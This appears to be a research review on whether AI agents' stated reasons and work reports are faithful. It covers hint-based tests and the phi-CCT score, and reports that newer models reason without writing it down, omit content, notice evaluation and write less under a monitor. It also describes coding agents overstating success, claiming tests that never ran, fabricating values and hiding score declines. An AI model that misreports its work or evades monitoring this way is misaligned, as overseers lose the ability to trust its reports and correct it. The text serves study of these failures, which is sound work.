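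### After a visible failure

A failed check made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty. The result fits the concern that people gradually stop checking an agent after seeing it succeed repeatedly, though here a single success may have been enough.

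Participants had little trouble with visible defects, because a failed check and a comment showed them where to look. Judgment calls rarely produce such a signal. For example, a program that compares a tuned classifier with an untuned one runs without errors, and so does one that measures crop yield per hectare. Unless the agent or some other software points out the choice, the supervisor has to think of it herself, as the more successful participants did with the refund.

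## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

A rationale can help a supervisor find the choice that needs questioning, but only if it gives the real reasons for that choice. Supervisors can't reliably check this by reading the rationale closely. In Anthropic's trial with the farming data, a coin flip had decided which option the agent argued for, and none of the 50 analysts guessed this from its arguments. Researchers who study faithfulness therefore change something in the model's input and record what happens to its decision and its explanation.

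### Changing one thing and asking again

In the basic test, an experimenter asks a model a question, then asks it again in a fresh session with one factor added, such as a word or a hint about the answer. If the decision changes, the factor probably caused the change, because the experimenter changed nothing else. She then checks whether the new explanation mentions the factor.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the open model Qwen2.5-72B. The model read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to decide whether the man was outdoors. It gave a 99.8% probability that the text left this open. When the experimenters changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave a 93.8% probability that the man was outdoors. It explained that he was sweeping the ground, which was also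 true in the first version.

Most readers would accept that explanation without thinking to ask about the color of the building. Experimenters have to measure what affects a model's decisions, because they can't reliably infer it from what would matter to a person.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because an explanation that mentions the added factor may still omit others that nobody varied. For this reason, Atanasova and colleagues, who in 2023 introduced the version that inserts words, reported only a rate of unfaithfulness.

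### The early experiments

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with hints that pointed to wrong answers. In one version, the correct option was (A) in every worked example in the prompt. In another, the user suggested an answer. The hints cut accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 reasoning tasks, and the models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a hinted answer and found only one that mentioned the hint.

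In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic edited a model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut the chain of thought short, added a mistake to it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, and then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is corrupted, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning. How much the models relied on their reasoning varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks the larger models relied on it less.

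The tests with added factors measure whether an agent's closing summary correctly describes the causes of its choices, which is a different property from the one Turpin and colleagues tested. A chain of thought can contribute to an answer because the model writes it first. The agent writes its summary after making all of its choices, so the summary cannot have caused any of them, though it can still describe their causes correctly.

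By 2025, developers were training models to reason at length before answering, which might have made the written reasoning a better record. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1's did so 39% of the time.

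All of these models are now far behind the best ones, and the method works less well on newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a hint test only works if the hint changes the model's answer. This happens less often with more capable models, which leaves few cases to examine. A developer could then find hardly any unfaithful explanations and still not know whether the model's explanations are faithful.

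### Scoring what an explanation mentions and what it leaves out

If a test only counts how many of the influential factors an explanation mentions, a model could pass by repeating the whole question every time, and a reader would learn nothing about which factors mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) proposed that a useful explanation must also leave out factors that had no influence. It measured, over many examples, how strongly a factor's influence correlated with whether the explanation mentioned it.

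Siegel and colleagues simplified this measure into the phi-CCT, where CCT stands for Correlational Counterfactual Test. Each added factor gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether it changed the decision and one for whether the explanation mentioned it. The phi-CCT is the correlation between the two labels. Suppose experimenters add 100 factors, one at a time, with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
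|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Did not change it | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

For a table of this kind, the correlation is the product of the two "agreeing" cells minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

phi-CCT = (8 × 72 − 12 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 16 × 84) = 480 / 1,466 ≈ 0.33.

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned every factor that changed a decision and no others. A score of 0 would mean that mentioned factors were no more likely to have mattered than unmentioned ones, and a negative score would mean they were less likely. The score of 0.33 here means that a mention is real but weak evidence that a factor mattered. Of the 16 factors mentioned, 8 (50%) mattered, compared with 20% of all factors. A reader relying on the explanations would still miss 12 of the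 20 influential factors.

Phi-CCT gives explanations no credit for mentioning influential factors if they mention the other factors just as often. If the explanations mentioned 19 of the 20 influential factors and 76 of the other 80, a simple count of the influential factors mentioned would give them 95%, but their phi-CCT would be 0.

The phi-CCT also has a weakness, because its score depends on how often the added factors influence the model's decision. In the table, explanations mention 40% of the influential factors and 10% of the rest. If only 2 in every 100 factors were influential, the same rates would lower the score from 0.33 to about 0.14. Influential factors can be this rare in practice, since randomly inserted words seldom change a model's decision. Siegel and colleagues therefore also propose a measure that does not depend on how common influential factors are. They ask the model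 for both concise and comprehensive explanations, and test how well mentions separate influential from uninfluential factors across the different lengths.

Some scores overstate faithfulness. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) discusses a score that counts a failure only when a factor changes the decision and the model doesn't mention it, then divides by the total number of examples. If the factor changes the decision in only 2 of 100 examples, a model that never mentions it still scores 98%. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret a reported faithfulness score.

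Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure they used. This doesn't contradict Lanham and colleagues' finding, since a large model could rely less on its written reasoning and still be better at naming what influenced it.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues instead reason that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting the model's decisions in similar cases. They apply the prediction test for an informed reader, using other AI models as the readers.

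In the experiment, one model judges a case and explains its answer. For example, it might judge whether a patient has heart disease, based on age, chest pain, cholesterol and other features. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer, along with a new patient who differs in at most two features. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The new cases come from real datasets, so they describe plausible patients.

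Mayne and colleagues report the predictor's improvement as a normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that was achieved. The experiments on what readers learn from a text use the same measure. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made the predictor less accurate overall.

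Explanations from all 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, improved predictions, with normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The raw improvements, averaged over five predictors on 7,000 pairs of cases, were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Replacing the explanations with the models' reasoning text led to the same conclusion. These results are the best evidence so far that rationales from fairly recent models contain information about how those models decide.

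The gain varied widely, and was 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

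On the income task, predictors were no more likely to be misled when a person's sex, race or age changed than when it stayed the same. Changes in education and occupation misled them more. This suggests that the models didn't hide socially awkward reasons more than other reasons. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant facts. That explanation seems right for these tasks, but the dilemma shows that it won't hold everywhere.

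### How a rationale can predict well and omit the cause

A rationale can have a good prediction score without giving the cause. Suppose the agent from the invented run always picks whichever dataset gives its method the better early result, but always says it picked the one with cleaner labels. In 80 of its next 100 choices between two datasets, the one with the better result also happens to have cleaner labels. A researcher guessing at random would be right about 50 times. If she believes the rationale, she will be right 80 times, a normalized gain of 60%. That is well above any model's overall result in the experiment, even though the rationale leaves out the only cause. She will be wrong about the 20 choices in which the agent passed over cleaner data for a better result, and those are the ones she most needs to know about.

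Mayne and colleagues ran a comparison that helps show how much of the gain comes from a model's knowledge of itself. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's reasons.

| Model that made the decision | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
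| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations improved prediction more than an outsider's in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the outsider's explanation gave roughly nine tenths of the gain, so another competent model, given only the question and the answer, could have written most of what made these rationales useful for prediction.

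On a charitable reading, models often decide for similar reasons, so one can correctly describe another's. This may well be true of heart disease. It would be less reassuring if a model had an unusual reason, because another model's explanation would miss it, and the small advantage of the model's own explanation suggests that its own might often miss it too.

### Objections to changing the input

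In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that tests which alter a model's input do not suit explanations written by language models, because the tests come from research on simpler systems and carry over assumptions that no longer hold.

One complaint about these tests is that a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so a changed answer may not be due to what the test added to the prompt. A second is that trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change an answer, so a test that treats two prompts as "the same except for the hint" may be measuring the model's general instability. A third concerns tests that delete parts of the input and assume that each part contributes separately. A model may keep predicting a review's sentiment after every emotional word has been removed, because it falls back on what it learned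 in training. Altered text can also look unnatural and cause odd behavior, such as a refusal.

Earlier work had already answered part of this criticism. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of randomness by running two models many times and calculating the score of a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would reach a normalized gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the real explanations. For a Gemma model, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness explains about a third of the shortfall in the first model and a seventh in the second. Mayne and colleagues also used real cases, which avoids most of the unnatural text. Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude prediction tests in a footnote, so they don't say how much of their criticism applies to those tests.

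The complaint about commas is harder to dismiss. If any extra adjective would have changed Qwen's answer about the man sweeping, calling "greyish" the reason would be misleading. The honest explanation would have been that the model's answer was nearly arbitrary, even though its probabilities looked decisive. Experimenters could control for this by also testing harmless edits. If a harmless edit changes 10% of decisions and a hint changes 30%, about a third of the hint's apparent influence is instability. Studies should measure this instability separately, but Herrewijnen and colleagues note that they rarely do.

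The sentiment example seems to me to cut the other way, or at least both ways.

If an explanation attributes a prediction to the emotional words, but removing them doesn't change the prediction, the explanation was wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this.

On a more basic level, they also think real introspection is unlikely, because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any special view of how it reached the answer. The small advantage of models' own explanations counts against the strongest form of this claim. It appeared even in the Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning before they answer and so had none to reread when explaining themselves.

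Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer that people treat rationales as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how a model decided. This suits a doctor weighing the evidence for two diagnoses, but it suits a researcher less well when how a choice was made determines whether the result is biased. They also accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Training models to name what influenced them

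Developers can train models to explain themselves faithfully if experimenters can score faithfulness. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in this way. They added either a random word or a nudge, such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, to each question and recorded whether the model's decision changed. The model then saw its decision in a new session and explained it. It earned a reward if it mentioned an addition that had changed the decision, or left out one that had not.

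With random words added, the phi-CCT on new questions rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The best score with either kind of addition was 0.664, up from near zero. The skill also carried over to new tasks, with scores of up to 0.691 on datasets not used in training.

The training carried over poorly to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 when the addition was someone's opinion. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on opinions didn't help either model with random words. An agent trained to admit that it followed a user's hint may therefore not admit that it dropped a dataset after a bad result.

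In a second experiment in the same paper, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their decision. Training raised the correlation between their answers and the truth from near zero to about 0.54 and 0.55. Yet when the same models explained their decisions in prose, they usually failed to mention the added words, and often wrote that the word had no effect. A researcher may therefore learn more from a direct question ("would you have switched datasets if the first result had been good?") than from a general request for reasons, although these models needed special training before their answers were informative.

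The gains may be somewhat smaller than they look. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which additions mattered. A model's decisions can shift during training, so part of the improvement could come from decisions moving toward the old records. Cheah and colleagues also balanced the data so that half of the additions mattered. On such data, a model would score 0.536 if it mentioned 77% of the additions that mattered and 23% of those that didn't. If only 2 factors in 100 mattered, the same rates would produce a list of about 24 factors, of which only one or two mattered.

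### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the chain of thought was a fragile way around these problems. It had seemed promising because a reader could compare an agent's rationale with the reasoning that came before it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this an opportunity for oversight, but warned that it might be fragile.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers follow a model's work are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*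 (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

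OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at where the two abilities come from. Models that predict text better after their initial training, and models with certain design changes, are better at reasoning without writing it down. Later stages of training can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning text.

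Together, these findings mean that a missing reason is weak evidence that there wasn't one, but neither means that models are giving false reasons. Choosing between two datasets takes far less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so an agent could plausibly do it without writing anything about the choice. AISI still considers monitoring useful for tasks that need long reasoning. An agent might therefore leave a readable record when it works out a complicated statistical design, but none when it decides to keep a baseline at its default settings.

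Tests that compare decisions with explanations don't need the chain of thought, so they still work after this change. But models may behave differently when they suspect a test. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew that a monitor was watching. Mayne and colleagues also saw occasional signs of such awareness. An agent's score on a faithfulness test could therefore be a poor guide to the rationales it writes in ordinary use.

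### Applying the tests to research choices

A model can answer a question about heart disease in seconds, so experimenters can repeat the question thousands of times. The invented research run took a night, and the researcher would learn little from repeating it once with a better result on the film reviews, because the agent might behave differently by chance. If the agent switches 90% of the time after a bad result and 60% of the time after a good one, she needs about 32 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

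She could save most of this by restarting the agent just before the choice, with only one number in the log changed. She could change the early result from 0.4 points worse to 0.4 points better and run only the agent's next step, which takes minutes. The saved files must match the edited number, or the agent may respond to the mismatch instead of the new result. The method works better for early choices, because by the time of a late choice, more of the log depends on the edited number.

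Decisions with several causes are harder to test. The phi-CCT counts a factor as influential only if adding it changes the decision. Suppose either the bad result or the badly organized files would have been enough to make the agent drop the film reviews. If only one is fixed, the agent still drops them, so the test counts neither as influential. Testing combinations of factors would show that both mattered, but five yes-or-no factors have 32 combinations, and each needs repeated runs. Mayne and colleagues let two features change together for a similar reason, which was feasible because each case was one short question.

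Someone also has to think of the factor to vary. Hints are easy to vary because the experimenter wrote them, but nobody would have varied the agent's habit of tuning only its own method without already suspecting it. A lab can get around this by planting a cause, as Anthropic did with its coin flips. For example, it might give the agent a dataset on which the new method is known to fail early, then check how often the agent's page gives that failure as the reason it moved on. This would test only the planted cause, and the training results give little reason to expect that honesty about one kind of influence extends to others.

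Scoring is also harder. Cheah and colleagues could search an explanation for the inserted word, but a research summary might include the sentence "early trials informed the choice of data", which mentions the early result but omits that the method had lost. A person would have to judge whether a reader could work out the real reason from that sentence, and two people might disagree.

The prediction test is probably the easiest for a lab to adopt, because it can use past runs. Colleagues, or another model, would read about one of the agent's choices with or without its rationale, and predict a choice it made in a different run. The lab would need to pick later runs in which the stated reason and the suspected one would lead to different choices, such as a run with clean labels and a bad early result. Otherwise, a false rationale could score as well as the one in the example of the 100 datasets.

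## Coding agents' reports compared with their logs

Researchers need only a good log to check whether an agent described its work accurately and completely, whereas testing whether it gave its real reasons takes many repeated runs. Coding sessions provide the best logs available. A single transcript often preserves the log, the agent's plan and its closing report, so researchers can compare what the agent planned, did and reported.

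Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's results all come from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. The logs contain 355,942 actions. Records from other kinds of agents are often less useful. The researchers considered repeating their study outside coding, but one of the two collections they looked at stored only actions and screen coordinates, and none of the agent's text.

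### How much of the work a report mentions

To compare prose with actions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted both into six types, such as reading, writing and executing. They split each report into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions).

The share of logged actions missing from a report averaged 0.906, so reports referred to 9.4% of the actions on average. In a second test, a language model saw only the report and listed the types of action it implied. The list's F1 score is twice the number of entries that match the log, divided by the combined length of the list and the log. It averaged 0.202, which is why Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log.

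Both results depend heavily on how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. If each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 7% of the actions. A model that correctly listed four of the 59 would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13, close to the actual median of 0.14. An agent could raise both scores by listing every file it opened, but that would make its report worse.

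Reports also left out nearly as much of the log in good sessions as in bad ones. The omitted share was only 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, so a reader can't use the amount of detail in a report to judge how well the work went.

### Reports that drift back toward the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. In the SWE-chat sessions, they dropped an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. To measure how far a log *L* departs from a plan *P*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated

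divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|.

Here |*P*| is the number of planned steps. LCS, the length of the longest common subsequence, is the largest number of those steps that appear in the log in the planned order, with any other actions in between. They then tested whether the report *R* fits the plan better than it fits the log:

drift = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write a fix, run the tests and write documentation, but skips the tests. Three of the four planned steps appear in the log in order, so divergence is 0.25. The agent then reports a fix, a successful test run and new documentation. All three claims match the plan but only two match the log, so drift is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

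Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median drift (how much better the report fit the plan than the log) was zero. Drift rose as the agent's actions diverged from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to fit the log at least as well as the plan when agents followed their plans, but to fit the plan better than the log when agents departed furthest from their plans.

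Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so drift can't be positive. The further the log departs from the plan, the higher drift can go. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that doesn't remove this effect. Pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would be a useful check. If drift rose just as steeply with those reports, we couldn't infer anything from the rise about how agents write their reports.

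The idea is still worth testing, because such drift would hide what a supervisor most needs to see. In the invented research run, the page describes one dataset and one comparison, as the plan did, but leaves out the film reviews, where the agent departed from the plan. Such departures often involve a judgment call that nobody approved. They are not a bad sign in themselves, and divergence did not predict whether developers later changed the agent's code.

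### Claims with no action behind them

Some reports describe things that never happened. In one, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had only read files and searched the text of the test files, without running any tests. In another, the agent wrote that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, the shared copy of the project, but the log ended with two commands that only display the state of the local files.

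The drift measure would miss the false claim about tests, because it counts a text search and a test run as the same type of action. In the reports, 32.0% of claims concerned outcomes, such as passing tests or a fixed bug. A log can support such a claim only if the agent did something to check the outcome.

To estimate how many claims were false, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported the claims that simple rules could not settle. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts.

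| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. Given how often each of them answered "supported", chance alone would produce agreement on 45. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is therefore (55 − 45) / (99 − 45), or about 0.19. In most of the disagreements, the model gave the agent too much credit, so its overall figure of 35.3% of claims unsupported is, if anything, too low. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that figure but draw no conclusions from it.

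Other AI reviewers have made the same kind of mistake. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that model judges treat confident closing language as evidence that an agent finished its task. In one set of tasks where a database recorded the true outcome, agents that explicitly signalled completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. A lab that asks a second model to review an agent's work may therefore get a judgment that depends on how confident the agent sounded.

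### What readers can answer from the reports

A good report can skip most actions and still contain what the reader needs. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how many questions about a coding agent's work could be answered from its reports. The agent tried to fix 37 real bugs in open-source Python projects. For each bug, it reported to the user after each of four stages: investigating the bug, writing a fix, running tests and assessing the remaining risks.

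A language model extracted facts from the full record of the work and turned them into questions with reference answers. Topics included failures, decisions, risks and progress. Another call to the model answered the questions from different parts of the record, and a separate step graded the answers. After a few exclusions, 4,799 questions remained.

| What the reader saw | Average length in characters | Score |
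|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far, with the user's instructions | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record, including the agent's reasoning | 167,389 | 92.7% |

When Xu and colleagues put the questions to a copy of the agent's session, it scored 93.6%, so the agent could have supplied nearly all of the information missing from its reports. The final reports were also incomplete for the 30 bugs whose fixes passed hidden tests. They supported 57.1% of the answers, compared with 91.9% for the full record.

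Some of the missing information hardly matters. One question was about the names and purposes of two test scripts the agent had written, which few supervisors would need. Another was about a risk in a fix to Django, a widely used web framework. With certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password and then visited the site from another device could trigger a server error instead of an ordinary logout. The agent had worked this out but did not explain in its reports when the error would occur.

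To test whether the gap came from trivial questions, Xu and colleagues had two models label 200 questions by whether the answer would help a supervisor. On the 125 questions that both models labeled relevant, readers scored 55.3% with the reports and 91.4% with the full record, a gap of 36 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to come mostly from trivial questions, although no human supervisors checked the labels.

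The gap also doesn't seem to depend on one model's way of writing questions. When a DeepSeek model extracted the facts, wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers for the same sessions, the gap was 39.8 points, down from 40.7. However, Xu and colleagues chose the 37 bugs from batches they had already analyzed, and these included fewer hard bugs than their full collection of 76. The gap was wider for the other 39 bugs.

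### Why a brief mention is not enough

Two people examined 195 pieces of information that readers could not recover from the reports. After weighting, they estimated that the reports mentioned 55% or 59% of this information without enough detail to answer the question, and left out another 42% or 34% entirely.

Xu and colleagues added brief mentions to the reports in 99 cases, but the readers' scores did not improve. Adding evidence from the log raised scores by 19 points compared with a mention alone, although this evidence sometimes contained much of the reference answer. Excluding the cases with the most overlap reduced the gain to 14 points.

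A sentence such as "early trials informed the choice of data" would therefore be of little use to the researcher in the hypothetical run, because it leaves out the poor result. It would still pass a checklist that covers only whether a report mentions each event.

When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, readers' scores rose from 67% to 75% on the questions used for this test. Telling the model to focus on the kinds of information that reports usually lack did not raise scores further. The agents could evidently have written more informative reports at the same length, but much of what was missing would probably need more space.

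Failures accounted for 17% of the gap, while decisions, rejected options and assumptions together accounted for 9%. In one failure, the agent temporarily undid its changes to run the tests on the original code, but a command crashed before the tests started. The agent had to restore its work from backups and try again. Its reports gave only the eventual results. The omission may have been harmless, but a reader who sees only the successful attempt can't judge that.

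Xu and colleagues also had a model play the supervisor and write the agent's next instructions. Adding a fact that the reports had not conveyed changed these instructions 19 percentage points more often than adding one they had. It is less clear that the model used the new fact itself, and human supervisors might respond differently.

The agent's own score suggests that the researcher could learn more with little effort by asking it questions. If she asked "Did you try any other datasets, and what happened?", the agent would probably mention the film reviews, but she would have to think of the question. The 93.6% applies to facts about the work, such as which command crashed. An agent might accurately list both datasets and still give a false reason for choosing between them.

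### How often reports contain false claims

Estimates of how often agents' reports are false depend heavily on what researchers count. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, including those in SWE-chat. Developers objected to something the agent had done in 16,118 episodes, and 22.6% of these involved an agent's inaccurate account of its own work.

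In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were complete. The developer tried the feature and immediately got a database error because a column was missing.

The 22.6% is a share of objections, not of reports or sessions. It leaves out false claims that developers never noticed, or noticed and fixed without comment. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while objections overall became less frequent. But when Tang and colleagues analyzed code editors and command-line tools separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either. Some of the growth may therefore reflect the move to command-line agents, where inaccurate reports make up a larger share of objections.

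In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from randomly selected SWE-chat sessions against the records of the work, so their findings don't depend on complaints. Of these reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 of those 162 contained three or more. Yang and colleagues call such claims "unfaithful", but most are failures of accuracy in the sense used here, since they concern what the agent did and achieved rather than why.

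This is the best available estimate for ordinary use, but it is rough. One author judged the reports and another verified the judgments. Some claims could not be settled from the surviving records, and these did not count against the report. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so private company projects are missing.

To study what the false claims were about, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had conceded were wrong. Some fell into more than one category.

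| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" from a line of output that showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating it as the cause |
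| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new version was running well, but the health check described the old one |

In all four examples, the agent had done real work. A supervisor who looked up the 225 tests would find that they had passed, and might then trust the word "Done" more. It is more useful to check which action established the specific outcome in the report, because all the tests can pass even if the agent sent the changes to the wrong place.

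Unsupported explanations of causes made up 7.4% of the claims. They may be more common in research, where the purpose is often to explain a result. For example, an agent might change several things at once, see a problem disappear and name one of the changes as the cause. A researcher makes the same error by crediting extra weighting for a gain that came from tuning.

Yang and colleagues also built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims and was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. The same model caught only 60% when they simply asked it to find such claims. The checker did much better than the lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, though it may share some errors with the human annotations used to score it. Its results imply that about a fifth of the claims tested were false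 or unsupported.

### Where false claims come from

An agent can give a false report without trying to mislead. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool fails to return a value. In 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agents stated a value anyway or invented a reason for not giving one. The main cause was that nothing in the tool's response marked the failure. When the response marked it, the agents reported it honestly. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named failure as a possible result reduced fabrication about tenfold.

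Clear instructions may also prevent claims about tests that never ran. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment in which four coding agents were instructed to write new tests. The researcher could read the actions of two of them, and those logs show a test run before the closing message in all 288 steps. Running tests does not guarantee an accurate report, however. Across all four agents, 13 messages claimed more than the code delivered.

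### When an agent admits failure

Admissions of failure have proved much more accurate. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build, extend or improve other agents. They compared 61 final reports from the building and improving tasks with the recorded actions, files and feedback. They counted a report as contradicted only if this record showed that it was wrong, a stricter test than Yang and colleagues used.

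| | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

If the nine contradicted reports had been spread at random among the 61, the chance that none would fall among the 21 admissions would have been under 2%. With so few admissions, their true error rate could still be as high as about 13%. But the pattern makes sense, because an agent can easily write that its work is complete when it isn't, and has little reason to report a failure that did not occur. An admission should therefore change a reader's beliefs far more than a claim of success does.

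In one of the contradicted reports, the agent vouched for the final version of a code-repair program. The file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An earlier version may have worked, but the agent had no evidence about the final one.

Even when nothing contradicts an agent's claim that it finished a task, the claim is weak evidence that the work is good. Across the 50 attempts to build a new agent, the average score on cases the builder had not seen was 11.2 out of 100. Eleven builders finished with scores of at least 90 on their practice cases, but their agents averaged 9.9 on the new ones. A builder could accurately report its practice score and still badly mislead the user about how well the agent works.

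### How far coding resembles research

In the *AgentSWE* case closest to research, a DeepSeek model tried to improve an office assistant. Over several rounds, it changed the assistant and measured the effect on a set of practice tasks. In the second round the average score rose from 72.8 to 76.5, and this version became the final one. The model's own notes recorded that the assistant had become worse at four tasks. Its score on a meeting summary fell from 97 to 0, for example, and its score on a spreadsheet task fell from 99 to 5.

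The final report left out all four declines. It also stated that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although one of them had scored 36 and 22. On new tasks, the modified assistant averaged 40.6, compared with 55.8 for the original. Anyone who knew about the declines would have had good reason to doubt the improvement before running those tests.

This closely resembles the invented research run, in which the agent reported higher accuracy and omitted the lower balanced score. In both cases, readers need the unfavorable results to interpret the favorable one. The cases are less alike in other ways, and most of the differences suggest that closing summaries will be less reliable in research than in coding.

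A developer can often test a claim by using the software. The missing database column, for example, was found within one message. A researcher who reads that accuracy rose to 91.3% has no similar way to check it. Counts based on users' objections, such as those of Tang and colleagues, would therefore miss more false claims in research.

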